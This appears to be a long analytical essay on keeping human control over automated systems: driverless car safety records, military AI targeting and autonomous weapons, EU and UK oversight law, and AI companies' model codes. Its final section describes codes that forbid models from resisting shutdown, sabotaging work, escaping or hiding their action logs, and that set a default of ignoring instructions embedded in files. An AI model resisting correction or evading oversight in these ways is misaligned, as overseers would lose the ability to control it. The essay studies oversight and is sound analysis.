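Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. The best independent evidence on their safety is a study by Teoh and colleagues, who work with IIHS. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four urban areas. They left out freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not then operate.

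During those years companies had to report even minor scrapes to the federal government, while people often failed to report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, which would have meant about 200 crashes over the same distance.

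Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. A few doubtful judgements about which crashes to count could not explain so large a difference. However, the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller. The study also provides little evidence about deaths, because American drivers cause only a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even ordinary drivers might have had none in 50 million.

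Newer figures are encouraging but harder to compare. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from 291 in the previous quarter. California counts any contact, however minor, so this rate is not evidence that the cars have become worse than the human drivers in the IIHS study. Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

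Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors in the IIHS study, because they did not publish their mileage and no federal rule required them to. IIHS also warns that reading reports one by one will not work for much larger fleets. Regulators could therefore lose track of how safe driverless cars are as fleets grow, even if the cars remain safe.

### Tesla's two services

Tesla chose the route that Google abandoned. About 1.7 million people pay for its driver assistance, according to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), and a new version, which the driver must still supervise, began reaching North American cars on 21 November.

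*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of Tesla, counts 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which airbags deployed in Teslas using driver assistance. That is well over twice the number a year earlier, and Motorhead calculates that crashes grew faster than miles driven. City driving, which is harder, made up more of the total, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the software or the people supervising it got worse. The count also leaves out crashes that attentive drivers prevented.

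Tesla's separate robotaxi service began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars. By August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that in its best week up to mid-October the service covered 558,000 miles with no safety monitor aboard, while Waymo had averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring. Lambert adds that Tesla was slightly ahead of Waymo in Austin that week. In December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles but did not say whether this included supervised ones, according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

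Tesla's first robotaxi safety report covered about 3.1 million miles without an injury, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance, or 2.9 per million miles. That rate seems high compared with the IIHS study's 4.06 police-reportable crashes of all kinds, so the comparison may overstate Tesla's safety advantage.

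Tesla's remote staff have more direct control than Waymo's. According to Techyes, they occasionally drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, usually to move it out of a bad position.

Tesla has shown that a company can get from driver assistance to driverless cars, but it too has had to limit them to chosen areas. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders on 3 December that he was "99% confident" unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027 (Ehsan, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, 2026). He was more cautious about private ownership of the Cybercab, a Tesla without a steering wheel or pedals. The software that would let owners rescue a stuck car is unfinished (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

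### How California stopped Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, which Teoh and colleagues think probably injured her further. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to leave the traffic lane after side impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fail-safes of this kind, but a fail-safe works only if the system classifies its situation correctly.

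California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and within days Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. The department judged the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. It said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and that officials had learned of it from another government agency. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

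The regulator reversed this delegation 22 days after the accident, even though a large company had invested billions of dollars in the driverless cars. The reversal disrupted the public little, because San Francisco still had buses, human drivers and Waymo. But the regulator depended on someone telling it what had happened.

### Whether the safer firms won

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their main example of a market that rewards safety. They describe Waymo as cautious and successful, Cruise and Tesla as more aggressive, and Uber's self-driving unit as notoriously lax, and they think these differences in safety partly explain why some companies did better than others. Uber and Cruise fit this account. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber gave up the unit two years later. Teoh and colleagues also blame crashes for the end of both companies' programmes.

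Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, however, and Waymo also had an early start and a very rich parent company. Nobody can rank the four by crash rate. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies, but without Cruise's mileage this does not show that it crashed more often. Both failed programmes ended after one notorious accident, and in Cruise's case a regulator acted before customers did. The market may therefore respond more reliably to scandals than to a poor average safety record.

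Tesla fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account less well. Its robotaxis remain well behind Waymo's, as they would expect, but its driver assistance, a product Google considered unsafe, has attracted far more paying customers than their account would predict. One reason may be that a supervising driver takes much of the blame for a crash. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the test driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment. Tesla can also choose its regulators to some extent, and most of its robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which Kothari notes have fewer restrictions.

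The record therefore supports the claim that a company benefits from safety when it removes the driver and cannot blame anyone else. It gives less support to the broader forecast that people will stay in control. Waymo gets permission to replace more human drivers by being safe, so whether people keep control depends on what power they still have over the fleet.

### Who controls a driverless car

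A Waymo passenger chooses the destination, and the company chooses the area and conditions in which its cars will drive. Nobody approves individual manoeuvres. In a supervised Tesla, the driver can override any manoeuvre but has to notice the danger in time.

A passenger or another road user may notice a single bad decision by a Waymo car, but finding a pattern of errors requires crash reports and mileage data, which only some companies publish. The passenger can ask the car to pull over, Waymo can withdraw its cars from a type of road, and the state can stop the whole service. People injured in a Waymo crash have an obvious company to sue, but if the crash involves Tesla's supervised system, Tesla can argue that the driver should have been watching.

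Waymo has shown that it can withdraw its cars from some roads. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and returned to them at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that it gave about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August, 13% fewer than at the April peak, and then reached a record in September.

Stopping the whole service would be harder in a city that relied on it. Waymo had over 1,200 cars in San Francisco in September and plans to expand its total fleet from about 4,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. If enough drivers quit, passengers would have few alternatives on the day a regulator suspended the fleet.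 Most adults can still drive, so a city could replace the cars with human drivers much sooner than a hospital could train new radiologists, but it might take months.

A regulator deciding whether to suspend a fleet would also have to weigh the crashes that human drivers would cause in its place. At the rates in the IIHS study, there would be about three more police-reportable crashes for every million miles that people drove instead. Those extra crashes are a good reason to keep a safe fleet running, but they also make the threat of suspension less credible. A city could keep the threat credible by licensing several companies that use different software, so that it could suspend one and leave the others on the road.

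## Military targeting and autonomous weapons

California's regulator took 22 days to stop Cruise's driverless cars, but no regulator has that power over an army in the middle of a war. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their forecast, so war does not test their prediction directly, but it shows whether the controls they recommend can work under the harshest kind of competition.

Speed often decides who wins a fight, and a target may escape or shoot first while someone checks it. Enemies also jam radio links, and a supervisor who loses the link can't watch the weapon or stop it. Most of the harm from a mistaken strike falls on foreigners, who can't vote against the government responsible and have little hope of suing it. Under the cost rule for checks, war therefore gives armies less reason to check, because checking is harder and riskier and they bear less of the harm from mistakes.

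Armies have their own reasons to keep control, since a badly aimed weapon may hit their troops. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he wants a person to make every lethal decision in ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

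His story is better evidence for human responsibility than for human accuracy. He immediately told his commander that the decision had been his, which no machine could meaningfully do. But he thinks AI might have changed the outcome by pointing out contradictions between his sources. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of human and machine errors in combat like the one IIHS made for Waymo's cars.

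Military AI can affect the use of force in three places:

- *Targeting software* sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and people decide whether to strike them.
- *Autonomous weapons* select and strike targets without further approval.
- *Nuclear command* is the chain of sensors, communications and people through which a government decides whether to launch nuclear weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

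The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by sending a weapon into a certain area for a certain time and letting it select its own targets, so a person need not approve each strike. According to Lawfare, many people, even inside the Pentagon, wrongly believe that the directive bans some kinds of weapon.

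The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that a person can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces may use them. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.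 Congress has considered a provision, catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that would require the Pentagon to report such waivers within 30 days.

These rules rely mostly on testing and preset limits, as Narayanan and Kapoor would advise. They are weakest on targeting software. The review does not apply to a semi-autonomous weapon, which may find, track and prioritise potential targets as long as an operator makes the selection. This exemption holds however many targets the software proposes and however little time the operator has to choose. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right.

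The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December. Meanwhile, a Senate committee has approved a draft defence bill that would write the phrase about human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

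The Pentagon has expanded its use of AI faster than it has staffed the oversight of it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a government audit, which found that the division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. The directive requires weapons to follow the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan, but 29 of the plan's 64 measures were still incomplete in April. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the project's leaders expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

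### Maven and the pace of strikes on Iran

Maven is a targeting system made by the American company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

The number of people who reviewed those targets is not public, but the time available to them depends on simple arithmetic. If *n* people are reviewing at any moment and each of *N* targets needs *k* separate reviews, the average time for one review over a day of 1,440 minutes is at most

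1,440 × *n* / (*k* × *N*)

For 1,000 targets, this gives:

| Reviewers on duty at any moment | One review per target | Three reviews per target |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 24 minutes |

With 50 reviewers, the pace could allow real scrutiny. But however many staff helped prepare the decisions, a single commander who had to give final approval to every target would have at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping, and would mostly be trusting the staff and the software.

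Planners can avoid this bottleneck by reviewing targets before a war starts. Ten people working eight hours a day for 30 days would have 144 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. But a building that was a barracks when an analyst studied it may have another use by the day of the strike, so somebody still has to check for changes at the last moment, when time is shortest. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

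### The strike on the school in Minab

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so the cause had not been officially established. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

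Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision on a strike. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

The officials' three explanations could all be true, but they call for different remedies. Outdated intelligence can mislead a person as easily as a program, and a second reviewer who consults the same record will repeat the mistake. If officers ignored warnings, then somebody noticed the danger but lacked the power to stop the strike. Over-reliance on AI would be automation bias. None of these explanations contradicts Amodei's statement about the final decision, because a person can approve a strike without a good way to judge it.

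Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct. The SEC published a detailed account of Knight Capital's failure, and Waymo must report its crashes, but in this case even the company that built the model did not know what it had been used for. A government can investigate itself, but outsiders can't tell whether it has found the cause or fixed it.

Some of the time pressure was also a choice. The United States and Israel decided when the war would begin and could have struck fewer fixed targets on a single day, though they would have lost some surprise. Requiring a fresh image and a second, independent source for every target would hinder strikes on buildings much less than strikes on moving targets such as missile launchers, which may drive away while an officer hesitates.

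### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued in a public statement in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he thought the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine.

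On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out. It also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Maven was reportedly still running Claude during the war, so even a president who wanted to withdraw a model from military work could not do so immediately.

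The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though exceptions can last up to a year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links these provisions to the dispute.

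Both sides had an argument based on human control. A supplier that can switch off a weapon in wartime has unelected authority over it. But a supplier knows how its model tends to fail, and its refusal was one of the few outside checks on how the military uses AI. The memorandum keeps authority within the chain of command by weakening that check, so people remain in charge but fewer of them can refuse.

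### Drones that lose their radio link

In Ukraine, jamming gives both armies a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack on their own. With terminal guidance, an operator picks a target on a screen and the drone's software tracks it on the final approach, even if the radio link fails. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how Ukraine used such drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final targets, but after losing the signal the drones could correct their course and detonate on their own. Under the American definitions, these were semi-autonomous weapons.

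Russia may have gone further with the V2U, a drone it deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U as able to find, choose and attack targets without an operator, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and its account is hard to verify. After a 2021 United Nations report on Libya, where forces used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone without a data link against retreating fighters, some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer disputes this. The evidence for autonomy in the last stretch of an attack is therefore much stronger than the evidence for drones that choose whom to attack.

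Armies do not always use the autonomy their weapons have. Anduril, an American weapons company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied it. This restraint supports the stable-oversight forecast, but it depends on policy, and a commander could reverse it without new equipment.

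Jamming makes that restraint a military disadvantage. An operator can supervise a drone only while the link works. If the drone must abandon its attack whenever the link fails, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it may continue, the operator can't intervene when intervention is most needed. Monitoring, which has replaced approval in much civilian work, is therefore a poor form of oversight for this kind of combat. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the United States might develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors did.

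Limits that people set before launch still work without a radio link, but they are hard to define. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of enemy tanks chosen by a commander. The swarm sets off 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detects the tanks, and they have scattered by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. Narrower limits are safer. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself. It has high autonomy but little general capability, and civilians are unlikely to be carrying anything that resembles its target.

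### Nuclear command and the American and Chinese statements

Requiring a human decision is easiest to justify for nuclear weapons. Governments almost never have to decide whether to use them, and the loss from a mistake could be enormous, so the cost of a person's time hardly matters. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of this decision, and both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting.

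That agreement does not cover who or what provides the warnings and advice behind the decision. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He was a useful check because he relied on something other than the satellite data. A leader with a few minutes to act, whose warnings and advice all came from the same AI system, would keep the formal authority to launch but have little basis for doubting an alarm.

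Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, with a vaguer result. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Even if both governments meant it, the agreement Bessent described would allow a person to approve a target every 86 seconds, because that person would still be involved.

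### Treaty talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional arms since 2013. The United Nations later called for a binding treaty by 2026 that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Just Security wrote in July that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because governments disagree about what counts as such a weapon.

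A definition would not solve the problem of enforcement, and that problem also weakens Davidson's proposal that countries punish one another for reckless delegation. The same drone may be semi-autonomous one day and autonomous the next, depending on its settings and orders. A government that kept a human in control would have to trust its enemies to do the same. A ban on weapons that target people might be somewhat easier to enforce, because investigators could look for patterns in who had been attacked, though only after people had died.

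### Who decides on a strike

| | Targeting software | Drone that selects its own target | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the goal?** | Political leaders and commanders | The commander who sends it | The national leader |
| **Who approves the action?** | An officer, sometimes within minutes | Nobody after launch | The national leader |
| **Who would notice an error?** | Reviewers before the strike; investigators and journalists afterwards | Possibly nobody on the attacking side | Officers with an independent source of information |
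| **Who can stop or undo it?** | The chain of command, until the weapon is on its way | An operator, while the link works | The national leader, until launch |
| **Who bears the loss?** | People at the target | People near the target, including friendly troops | Whole populations |

Nobody can reverse a strike, so control depends on what people do before it. Armies are better placed than most organisations to keep formal authority, because they already have a chain of command and punish those who ignore it. Real authority is less secure. A staff that planned strikes by hand before Maven could presumably do so again, but not at 1,000 a day. A general whose plans depend on that pace would have to change them before giving up the software, and an army at war will be reluctant to give it up while its enemy keeps its own software.

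## Laws and company codes that require human control

The delegation forecast assumes that an organisation that keeps people involved will fall behind one that does not. A law can change this by binding all competitors, so that no firm gains by dismissing its reviewers first. American weapon designers must already comply with Directive 3000.09, and driverless taxi companies need state permits. Other laws cover decisions about loans, jobs and medical care, and AI companies have begun writing codes for their own models. A rule can keep people in control only while it is in force and the person it puts in charge can do the job.

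### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the high-risk uses. AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. The Act does not cover military systems.

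Article 14 obliges the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

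This list matches most of what Passi and Singh require of effective oversight, but it leaves out time. The Act requires organisations to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority, and to support them, but sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. The policy researcher Ben Green told the *Financial Times* that tight schedules and heavy caseloads are one reason oversight fails (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2025).

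Article 14 requires human approval of each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. The benefit shrinks if the same blurred photograph misleads them both. EU or national law can also waive the rule for police, border and asylum authorities where it treats a second check as disproportionate, even though a false match in those settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

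Another exemption covers some software that only does preparatory work for a person's assessment, provided it does not profile people. This makes sense for a program that sorts files. But the adviser in Aghion and Tirole's model also does only preparatory work, and he still makes most of the decisions.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to wanting technical standards and guidelines ready first. That is a reasonable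 motive, but firms will be choosing their systems and reorganising their staff before these duties apply.

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that took effect in 2018, limits automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as being refused a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

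The word "solely" makes the rule easier to evade. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections just by setting up a department of human reviewers, without seriously considering the technology's risks.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in general terms, arguing that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant had a poor score. Without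 the ruling, the duty to explain the score would have fallen on the lender, although only SCHUFA could explain it.

The court therefore looked at real authority and disregarded the lender's formal authority, but it did not specify how much reliance on the score is too much. Even careful clerks would follow an accurate score almost every time, so a regulator would need to know what clerks do when the score is wrong.

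The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the people affected and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. For many decisions, a human reviewer therefore gets involved only after someone complains. This works better for someone who knows that a bank wrongly refused her a loan than for someone who received worse terms and never learned why.

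In one respect, the British law is stricter about human approval that is only a formality. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a clerk's signature alone should not be enough to avoid that classification. However, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a later government could change how much human control the law requires without passing another Act.

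### Reserving refusals for clinicians

California has a narrower rule for health insurance. Insurers often use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Under the state's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. That person must consider the patient's own medical history. Software may still approve a treatment by itself.

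The law requires human review where the insurer has the least financial reason to provide it. A wrongful approval costs the insurer money, so it will want to catch those errors anyway, but a wrongful denial saves it money while harming the patient. Under the cost rule for checks, an insurer that bears little of that harm would drop the reviewer if the law allowed it.

A licensed reviewer may still not read the file. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of software that matched diagnoses to approved tests and procedures. Cigna disputed the account. California's rule would forbid that practice for decisions about medical necessity, because nobody could consider a patient's medical history in 1.2 seconds. To enforce the rule, the state would have to inspect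 how reviewers worked as well as who had signed.

### Whether required overseers catch errors

In the best-known study of such rules, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some left the final say to an official, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from earlier research that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and help its vendor and the agency using it avoid blame.

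Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Walter (2023) argues similarly about the AI Act, saying that regulators should rely on human monitors only in settings where monitors have been proven to prevent harm.

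Experiments since then mostly support them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published one in 2025 in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to overrule the AI.

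Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified job applicants of different races (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). People who worked alone, or with an unbiased AI, chose applicants of each race at about the same rate. When the simulated AI favoured one race, the people using it did too, in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people 13% more likely to pick candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. A simple exercise can help, but not nearly enough to cancel the AI's influence.

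Neither experiment put a real job or loan at stake, and in both the fault was a bias that could not be seen in any single decision. A reviewer who sees reasonable decisions one at a time may be unable to notice a pattern that an auditor would find quickly by putting them in a spreadsheet. The 2026 trial of coding agents tested visible faults, and the testers also approved most of the dangerous commands.

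Oversight has looked better in medicine. The doctors in Utah's pilot disagreed with about 9% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription, and the Swedish radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers than pairs working without it. They were trained specialists, and the radiologists could examine the original scan instead of relying on the AI's account of it. If a law merely requires a human reviewer, a tired clerk satisfies it as well as these doctors do. American policymakers still often write such laws. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as their default safeguard in both the White House's policy framework and new state legislation.

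### Precise duties and flexible ones

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes. Its usage data showed that experienced programmers were moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent, and it predicted that requiring approval would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It said regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, but thought it too early to prescribe a particular method for doing so.

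The evidence about tired reviewers supports the first part of this argument. The second part relies mainly on evidence from programming, which Anthropic acknowledges is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so a lawyer who stops approving each step might have no other way to monitor the work.

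Flexible duties are also harder to enforce. An inspector can count signatures, but there is no similar record of whether someone was "in a position to intervene." A company could point to a dashboard and a stop button and claim to comply. Article 14, which is already close to what Anthropic recommends, shows the difficulty. It describes what an overseer must be able to do but leaves the method open, and the EU postponed it partly because the standards that would make it concrete were not ready.

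Precise duties do not solve the problem either, because a signature is easy to count but may mean nothing. A better rule would specify the result that oversight must achieve. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a bank has trained its overseers. To learn whether they notice errors, an inspector could plant some and count how many they catch. Planting 100 would be enough to measure the share caught to within about ten percentage points. The inspector would have to give no warning, since reviewers who expected the test would probably try harder than usual.

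None of these laws requires an organisation to remain able to work without AI, so an overseer who has the power under Article 14 not to use a system may be unable to exercise it in practice. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act comes closer to addressing dependence. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave the suppliers of their critical computer services without disrupting their business. But a bank could satisfy that rule by planning to switch to another AI supplier. To preserve human skill, regulators would have to require regular practice without AI, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

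### Codes for the models themselves

Laws set rules for how organisations supervise AI systems. AI companies write codes that describe how a model should behave towards the people supervising it. Anthropic published a new code for its general-access models in January 2026, and Microsoft released a draft for its MAI models in September.

Under Anthropic's code, Claude must let the people with legitimate authority over it stop, pause or correct it. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in what it considers wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to prevent people from intervening. Anthropic says this kind of safety ranks above Claude's ethical judgement for now, because a model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone realising.

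The code mostly gives reasons and leaves Claude to apply them, with fixed prohibitions for a few extreme cases. Under the code, Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This partly addresses Kulveit and colleagues' worry that obedient machines could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. But the model would have to identify the order as illegitimate, and a company or government that wanted a more compliant model could train one.

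*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a code that Anthropic uses in training and can rewrite at any time. Anthropic's customers can adjust Claude's behaviour only within the limits the company sets. The document lists several Claude models among its contributors, so AI systems have already had a small part in writing the rules on how people oversee them.

Microsoft's draft is more procedural. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, summarises its main demands. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide records of its actions from human auditors. When it works alone, it must have an agreed stopping point, after which it needs new authorisation to continue. By default, it must give no authority to instructions in files, web pages or messages from other AI systems. It must fail a task rather than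 seriously violate the code.

Microsoft's code takes priority over business customers' policies, which take priority over users' preferences. The company alone decides what the code contains, though it consulted outside experts and focus groups and invited public comments for six weeks. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Microsoft describes the draft as the main document guiding how it trains its models, but the company had not begun using the draft in training when it was published. Microsoft planned a revised version for around the end of 2026, to guide development from 2027.

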